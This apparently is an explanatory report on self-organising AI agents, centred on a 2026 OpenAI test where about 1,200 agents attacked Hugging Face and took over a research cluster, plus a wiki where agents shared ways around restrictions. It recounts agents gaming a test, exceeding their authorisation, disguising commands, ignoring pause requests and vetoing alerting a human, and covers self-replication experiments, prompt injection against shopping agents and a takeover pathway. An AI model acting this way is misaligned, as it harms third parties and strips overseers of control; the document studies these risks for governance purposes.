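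A group may pursue something that none of its members wants. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argue that companies and other organisations can have beliefs and motives distinct from those of their members. Even a simple vote can produce a decision that differs from every member's view. Suppose three purchasing agents should sign a contract only if the supplier is cheap, reliable and fast, and they vote on each condition separately. If each agent thinks the supplier fails a different one of the three conditions, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the group signs a contract that each agent would have rejected.

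| | Cheap? | Reliable? | Fast? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

A group of agents can sign a contract that each of them would refuse alone. An owner who questioned them one by one would find none that favoured it.

### Coordination or coincidence?

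Agents can look organised when they are only reacting to the same event. If a thousand agents sell shares after the same headline, they may not have coordinated. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a way to distinguish coordination from a shared reaction and tested it on a guessing game.

In the game, ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They cannot see one another's guesses or how many others are playing. After each round, they see only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that think alike do badly. If all ten guesses are identical in every round, the total is always a multiple of ten and can never reach a target of 304. The agents need to take different roles, with some changing their guesses while others keep theirs.

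Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that agents provide jointly but not individually. Suppose the next total is too high whenever two agents make different moves and too low whenever they make the same move. Knowing one agent's move reveals nothing about the next total, but knowing both reveals the answer. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the whole group:

synergy score = what the group's current error reveals about its next error − the sum of what each agent's current guess reveals about it

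A positive score means that the group's behaviour contains information missing from its separate parts. Riedl compared the scores with those from records shuffled to remove the links between agents. The test can miss some coordination, because information shared by several agents lowers the score more than once.

The main experiment used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, split equally among three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a job, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Synergy appeared under all three, but only the groups with the third set settled into stable coordination. They did not win significantly more often than the others. Across all groups, the combination of synergy and agreement predicted success, but neither did alone.

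The evidence for synergy is limited. In one of the two main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, no more than chance would produce. The case therefore depends on combining results from many groups. Riedl also used only one task, and cautions that synergy can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought.

Even so, such tests are better than inferring teamwork from a good result, a practice that *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes as common in research on groups of agents. They would be hard to use in an open environment because they require records of what each agent did. They also measure coordination without showing where the goal came from. Riedl set the target, but a group that had chosen its own could get the same score.

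### General intelligence spread across a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI could instead appear first in a network of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this "patchwork AGI".

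Their argument starts from the premise that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough at one thing. Common standards such as MCP make it easy for these agents to find and use one another's skills. As more of them connect, the network can handle a wider range of tasks, until it can do nearly everything a person can. This could happen without anyone planning it, either gradually or quite suddenly if someone introduces a new agent that is much better at dividing up work. People could do some of the narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the objectives.

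Agents could organise around ends no one set without anybody noticing, because no one is responsible for testing the network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable, closely connected clusters.

They say their proposals concern future networks, not today's. One of their premises has also weakened. In December 2025, they wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human skills, but single models have improved quickly since then, and one may reach that range before any network does. A network with general abilities would also not necessarily have goals, just as a national economy has none even though it can build aircraft that no individual could.

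### 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

The strongest evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks.

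*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

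About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived. The first agent sent it notes on the work so far, and the newcomer began to coordinate the others, although nobody had appointed it leader. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into specialised jobs.

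The agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one file's owner stopped responding, a teammate checked how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. A later set of agents found the message board after 13 July and adopted the practice, so it outlasted the agents that had started it. As in the experiments on conventions, the habit spread without anyone imposing it.

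Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of this progress depended on agents willing to fail their own tasks. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little computing budget left and ask them to run risky experiments for the others. One agent agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that the results would save "hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise, and the first agent apparently went ahead. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments.

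These sacrifices may have seemed small, because many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The agent gives up 0.02 expected passes and the group gains one. But that gain is a reason to volunteer only if the agent cares whether the others pass, and OpenAI had not asked it to care about them.

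OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were not "a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

### Refusals and motives

Few agents refused to take part. Of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined. Wijk and colleagues describe one that saw the activity as malicious and stayed out completely. They looked for ethical objections in only 10 to 30 agents' records, so there were probably others. OpenAI reports that several "walked away". Some agents objected to particular steps, but no agent tried to alert a human. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person,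 and the first agent dropped the idea.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows the main reasons, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how OpenAI would score the test | 97 |
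| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

These results suggest that most agents were still trying to pass the test, the goal OpenAI had given them. Attacking Hugging Face was a new goal that no person had set, but for most agents it was a way to pass the test. But OpenAI found that others had stopped considering their own tasks and begun to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. Agents also adopted goals from one another too easily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

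The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Sharing information made the group more capable, but it did not correct this mistaken belief, which nearly all the agents held.

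According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not notice the problem until 19 July, by which time agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

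### How reliable is this account?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training in May and the later takeover of the research cluster. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

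Wijk and colleagues did not take payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that in some drafting and redaction decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again, though they stand by their findings. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford argues that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible.

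The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The total of 70,000 messages should be roughly right because the investigators counted them mainly by searching for fixed patterns of text. The figure of 700 attackers is less reliable because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement, and the investigators did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail. OpenAI's account agrees on the main points, but it is not independent confirmation because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work.

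### The German wiki

The agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki were also OpenAI's. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which researchers published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers. The agents' timed task was to look up information online, and they were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them.

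Their cooperation developed more slowly than in the Hugging Face incident. From 24 May, agents posted lists of useful links. On 16 June, they started addressing one another directly, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Willison, there were about 13,000 edits over the next week. When a moderator began deleting their pages, agents made backups. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names, so the number of agents could be higher or lower.

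The researchers think this was a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents organised themselves at least twice, on different tasks, and only one of those tasks involved hacking. The researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning, and could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, though Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people who said company officials had known about it for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. After the report appeared, OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that the AI had not followed human intentions, and compared it to others it had already disclosed. It said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and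 promised to publish its own framework. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was still notifying others less seriously affected by its models. Within days, researchers had found similar activity on more websites (Fortune, 2026).

### Warning or badly set task?

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, considers the Hugging Face incident a major warning. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test or opening a file of answers. Cotra judges that the incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. The next step would be for agents to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, which Cotra expects them to be able to do by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company.

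The incident also changed the mind of Joshua Gans, an economist who had argued for waiting for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI development. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says that this evidence now exists. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, whom Seetharaman and Satter quote, sees the greatest threat in "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than in a single superintelligent system.

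Others object to describing agents as turning against their makers. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly separates what the models did from what the system around them allowed.

This objection has good support. Agents given impossible tasks had no acceptable way to succeed. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. It found afterwards that the ChatGPT software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together on some tasks, and believes the unauthorised cooperation came from that training.

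A badly set task explains why an agent would cheat, but not why it would give up its own chance of passing to help others cheat. Calling the agents "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had rejected the goal OpenAI gave them, since most of them pursued it far too persistently, though a better word would not have protected Hugging Face.

Cotra's estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that agents will combine this kind of organisation with a sustained effort to deceive people. The investigators found little sign of such an effort. The agents often tried to get past automated checks, but only rarely thought about hiding from humans. Cotra acknowledges this and argues that agents with the same skills could have hidden much better if they had tried. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting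 power.

### What carries over to open ecosystems

These agents had unusually good conditions for cooperation. About 95% of those in the Hugging Face incident ran on the same research model, and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model. They were all trying to pass the same test, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. Some had enough compute to run for days. Agents on Moltbook, by contrast, had different owners and no common task.

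Agents in an open ecosystem often compete. An assistant trying to buy a concert ticket has no reason to help another buyer's assistant get the last seat. But some agents have compatible goals. If thousands of assistants are seeking refunds from the same airline, one that finds a persuasive argument loses little by posting it where the others can read it. Many of those assistants might also run on the same model. A campaign against the airline could develop without anyone planning it.

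How readily agents cooperate may depend largely on how developers train them. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, copies of o3 often withheld information despite instructions to maximise the group's revenue. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared information freely without such instructions. If OpenAI is right that its training encouraged this, other companies that train agents to work in teams could see the same effect. Nobody has shown that agents from rival companies would trust one another as readily.

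Such a group would also be harder to stop in an open ecosystem. The wiki activity stopped almost at once, probably because OpenAI ended the agents' runs, but no single company could do that to agents with a thousand different owners.

**The evidence for collective agency is graded "shown only in experiments", and the evidence for patchwork AGI is graded "argued only".** The first grade fits imperfectly, because OpenAI set up the Hugging Face test but did not plan for the agents to organise, and the attack harmed a real company. But those agents were taking a test, and the agents on the wiki were in testing or training. No one has documented agents with different principals organising themselves in this way during ordinary use.

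## Harm that no one can trace, read or stop

OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI at least ran all those agents and held their records. Any failure is harder to contain when agents have many different owners, because nobody may be able to work out who caused it, understand what the agents told one another, or shut them all down.

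### Following one bad purchase

Suppose a dental clinic tells its agent to buy a server for at most $10,000. The clinic's agent passes the job to an agent run by a purchasing broker. The broker's agent installs a price-comparison skill from a public registry and then orders a $20,000 server from a supplier's agent. The supplier refuses a refund.

| Organisation | What its records show | What they leave out |
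|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Its agent sent a request with a $10,000 limit | Whether the limit reached the broker's agent |
| Broker | Its agent placed a $20,000 order | Who started the task, and why the agent chose that skill |
| Supplier | An agent acting for the clinic accepted the price | Whether the clinic had approved it |

The limit may have disappeared in a summary, the broker's agent may have ignored it, or the skill may have changed it. A different party is at fault in each case, and no organisation can check the others' records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the log shows the agent that made the final request but not the one that started the task. *SARC* (2026) lists what a usable record would contain: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with which tool, on whose authority and under what limits.

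If the supplier is a fraud, tracing it may lead only to a name that anyone could have registered. Reid and colleagues point out that such an agent can cheat and come back under another identity. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tested whether the ordinary logs of several communication protocols could be used to identify the agent behind a problem. The logs scored 29.7% on a measure that penalises both missing the responsible agent and blaming the wrong one. With one protocol, they scored zero for every type of risk. Records that linked each message to the agent that used it, and to what happened next, raised the overall score to 95.5%. But these records help only if every organisation in the chain keeps them, and in an open environment nobody can require them to.

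Many organisations cannot trace agents even on their own systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person everywhere they used agents.

Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though always on a small scale. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each organisation signs its own agents' records. A signature proves that the organisation stands by a record, but the record may still be false.

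Even a complete record may not settle who is legally responsible. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, a requirement that is hard to apply when an agent acted by itself.

**The evidence grade for untraceable harm is "observed among AI agents in use".** The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer came forward only by choice, and anonymously. The evidence on joining logs across organisations comes from experiments.

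### Messages that people cannot follow

An investigator who has all of the agents' messages may still not understand them. If two delivery agents exchange the same request every day, they might shorten "Please confirm that pallet 14 will reach Leeds by noon on Tuesday" to "P14 LDS Tu12?". The short version takes less computation to process and works just as well, so both agents keep it. Later, one might write "as 212, B", which makes sense only to an agent that remembers deal 212. Reid and colleagues call this legibility collapse. It can happen without either agent trying to hide anything.

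Wijk and colleagues encountered a mild version of this at OpenAI, where most of the words in the agents' messages were still English. They first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, which probably explains the long strings of capitals and underscores.

Models can move further from ordinary language when people ask them to. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models developed variants that may be more efficient than natural language when explicitly prompted to do so. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) studies whether models can invent compact codes for one another without a human-designed vocabulary.

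Some systems pass one model's internal state directly to another instead of using words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that this lets agents exchange more information, but that outsiders can no longer read it. Better results on a task do not show what the agents exchanged, either. The paper also describes an audit that separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Whether some of these effects helped or hurt depended on the model's size.

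The paper also mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two agents recognised each other as machines and switched from speech to coded sounds. A fixed code like that is easy to translate with the right software, but a private shorthand that keeps changing is much harder to translate.

Reid and colleagues suggest making agents attach a plain-language explanation to each message. That would help an auditor, but the explanation might not match the agent's real reasoning.

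**Loss of readable communication has the evidence grade "shown only in experiments".** In most of these experiments, people either prompted the change or built it into the system. No one knows how far agents in ordinary use have drifted from readable language.

### No switch for the whole ecosystem

Moltbook's operators could take their site offline, but that would stop a failure only if it hadn't spread to other sites. Suppose a malicious skill makes agents send small payments to a thief. The registry that hosts the skill can delete it, but not the copies agents have already installed. A marketplace can suspend the affected agents, but they can go on trading elsewhere. A payment company can block the thief's account, but the thief can open another. All three would have to act at about the same time to stop the theft, but each sees only part of it.

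Reid and colleagues observe that parts of a solution already exist. Stock markets have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and emergency teams coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together to combine these measures. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt.

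An operator without legal protection has little reason to halt its platform when an alarm sounds. Suppose a one-hour halt would cost the platform's customers $1 million but prevent $50 million of losses across the ecosystem if the alarm is real. The halt is worthwhile overall if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. But if only $500,000 of the prevented losses would fall on the platform's own customers, the halt would leave those customers worse off even if the alarm were certainly real, and they might sue.

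An operator would probably need protection from such claims when it acts in good faith. It would also need permission to share customers' records with other operators, and assurance that competition authorities will not treat a joint suspension by rivals as a cartel. The protection should have limits, such as an agreed trigger and a deadline for restarting. Otherwise, an operator could use a false alarm to shut out a competitor.

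*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, calls for a way to shut down dangerous AI. A switch at one AI company would have helped in the Hugging Face incident, but would not stop agents running on other companies' models.

**The lack of any way to halt agents across many platforms has the evidence grade "observed in a comparable older system".** Computer worms have spread across networks that no single operator could shut down, leaving owners to clean their own machines. No known failure among agents in ordinary use has needed a halt across many platforms.

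### Agents that copy themselves

Stopping agents would matter most if they could multiply without permission. In what Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown until they form a population that keeps running after its original task ends.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a self-sustaining agent must do more than copy itself. It must also work without supervision, pay its own costs, persist over time and adapt. If a suitable computer costs $50 a day to rent, an agent that earns $60 a day can keep running, but must save for five days to pay for a copy's first day. An agent that earns $40 a day eventually runs out of money, however well it copies itself. An agent could avoid the rent by breaking into someone else's computer, but the owner may notice and turn the computer off.

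AI agents have quickly become better at copying models onto other computers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both installed an openly available model because they had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a model). Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, installed a copy of itself in 33% of runs.

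In a separate demonstration, a single prompt led Qwen3.6-27B to copy itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. The researchers then ended the experiment. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected computers.

As with harmful instructions, copies multiply only if each one produces more than one new copy on average. At a 33% success rate, each copy would need at least four equally easy targets. Copies can also spread by retrying failed attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a worm in an isolated network, where individual attacks often failed but the copies kept trying until one worked.

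These tests measure agents' ability to copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite research by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. It covers systems up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models with the highest success rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and that they had kept running despite shutdown attempts only in certain laboratory settings.

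METR concluded that models inside four AI companies could start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while people try to remove it. Nobody appears to have documented a self-sustaining population of agents outside a laboratory.

**The evidence for agents copying themselves is graded "shown only in experiments", and the evidence for a self-sustaining population is graded "argued only".**

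### Can companies cut the agents off?

One reply to these worries is that agents still depend on companies that can refuse to serve them.

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | How the agent could continue |
|---|---|---|
| A model on a company's servers | The AI company | Use a downloaded model |
| Rented computing | The cloud provider | Run on its owner's machine or a hijacked one |
| Bank or card payments | The bank or card company | Use cryptocurrency, or avoid costs |
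| An internet connection | The network provider | Leave copies running elsewhere |

The reply is strong for agents that use hosted models. In a single day, Anthropic made many OpenClaw agents too expensive to run by changing its subscription rules. But a company has to notice a problem before it can act, and OpenAI was slow to notice one even with its own agents.

The reply is weaker for a self-hosted agent with a downloaded model. Its internet provider could disconnect it, but would first have to know which customer's computer was causing harm. The copies that Air and colleagues studied carried everything they needed to run, so withdrawing access to a hosted model would not have stopped them. Some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it directly. Hugging Face could block those downloads, but agents could still copy the model directly.

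Hardware is a better limit for now. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre processor. Most household computers lack such a processor, and the computers that have one usually belong to organisations that would notice a large unexplained workload. This limit will weaken if smaller models become as capable. Companies can therefore make a self-sustaining population unlikely, but they cannot guarantee that they could stop one.

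### Who has to report an incident

Companies can't cut off dangerous agents they don't know about. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no US federal law broadly requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Fischer and Presta describe the main state and European rules.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
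|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Without undue delay |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an agent has yet clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient, but it is unclear whether the law required a report. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

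Without a clear duty to report incidents, companies have sometimes been slow to do so. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

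*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and appointed an official to design a reporting process.

### The case for independent investigation

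A report can establish what an agent did without explaining why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly defied its developer, since closer study has often found innocent explanations. The cause matters because correcting an ambiguous instruction will not help if training has taught the model to break rules.

In July 2026, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask whether agents deceived people or worked together, whether they might have done something worse, and which parts of their training encouraged the behaviour. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search the training data. METR had already documented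 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Outside scrutiny can help developers find incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It found a fourth, from January, only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

METR accepts that thorough investigations could take weeks or months. They also depend on access. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, because no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate.

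GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training and testing, and specifying which data developers must preserve. Mandatory reporting could make companies less candid, so the paper also recommends trying out legal protection for those that report early.

Most of these proposals concern the companies that build the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that openly available models and the agents built on them urgently need independent reporting too. Incidents involving these models would be easier to investigate in one respect, because anyone can download the model and test whether it repeats the behaviour. But the transcripts would be on private computers, and the owners may have deleted them or never known that anything went wrong.

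## What open interaction between agents is good for

Open interaction lets a small shop's agent reach thousands of customers, though it also lets a fraudster's agent reach thousands of other agents. Agents can be useful without it, for example by sorting email or writing code, so the case for open interaction rests on what people gain when their agents deal with strangers.

### Trades that were not worth the trouble

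In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market has costs of its own. A buyer has to find a seller, compare offers, agree on terms and check that the seller keeps them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that agents could do most of this work very cheaply, so people would make exchanges they would never have attempted before. (One of the five economists works for Amazon, which has a stake in how agents shop.)

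Suppose a lamp is worth $4 to its owner and $16 to a stranger across town. A sale would make them a combined $12 better off, whatever the price. But if each spends half an hour on advertising, messaging and haggling, and values their time at $20 an hour, the sale costs $20 and isn't worth making. If each instead spends three minutes briefing an agent, and the agents cost $1 in total to run, the sale costs $3 and leaves a gain of $9.

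The same reasoning applies to enforcement. Few people would spend half an hour claiming an $8 refund for a late parcel, but an agent could do it for a few cents, as long as someone can make the seller pay.

Cheap requests can also be a nuisance. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI-written cover letters can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. A second example shows how large this cost can be. Suppose plumbers' quotes for a job are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. On average, the best quote is then:

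lowest price = $100 + $100 ÷ (number of quotes + 1)

The table is for a customer who asks for the number of quotes that minimises the total cost. Each quote costs a plumber $5 in time, or 10 cents if an agent prepares it.

| Who handles the quotes | Customer's cost per quote | Quotes | Customer's total cost | Plumbers' cost of quoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | $10 | 2 | $153 | $10 |
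| An agent for the customer only | $0.10 | 31 | $106 | $155 |
| Agents on both sides | $0.10 | 31 | $106 | $3 |

When only one side has an agent, the customer saves $47 but the plumbers lose $145 worth of time. Agents on both sides remove most of that waste, so this benefit comes from agents interacting, not just from having one. It works only if software can price the job accurately. Part of the customer's $47 is also money that a more expensive plumber no longer earns.

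### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, tested simulated markets with agents on both sides. Customers' agents searched for a business, asked questions, received offers and paid. The markets had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were invented restaurants and building contractors.

Each customer wanted certain items and certain features, such as a meal at a restaurant with parking. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it included everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. For example, if the average price of a meal was $20, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 if the restaurant had parking and lost $18 if it didn't.

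Agents could learn about features such as parking by asking. With an ordinary keyword search, agents running on the leading commercial models produced larger total gains for customers than a rule that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The rule did not account for parking, however, so the experiment does not show that agents do better than a person who phones the restaurant.

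When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

The agents also accepted offers too quickly. Depending on the model and market, they took the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which would reward restaurants for replying fast rather than for serving good food. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers here were also identical, taking the first one did the customer no harm, but the same habit would harm customers whenever a better offer came later.

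Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. Prompt injections often diverted every payment from agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. These models are all old by late 2026, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

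Magentic Marketplace was open to every agent in the simulation, but one central server governed it by registering the agents, running the search and handling payments. Its results therefore support a marketplace with an operator (the federated tier) more than an environment without one.

### Agents trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods in person. The median price across the real market and three parallel test runs was $12, and people might not bother to negotiate sales that small.

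In a survey afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. One employee's agent had bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Project Deal had no comparison group of employees who traded for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals would have happened without agents. The participants were also colleagues with free money, who are less likely to cheat one another than strangers are.

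Evidence from ordinary shopping is more modest. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe handled $20 million of orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion it processed in total over the same period a year earlier. Agent orders have grown fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many as in the previous peak season, though Forter sells services to online shops and counts only orders on its own network.

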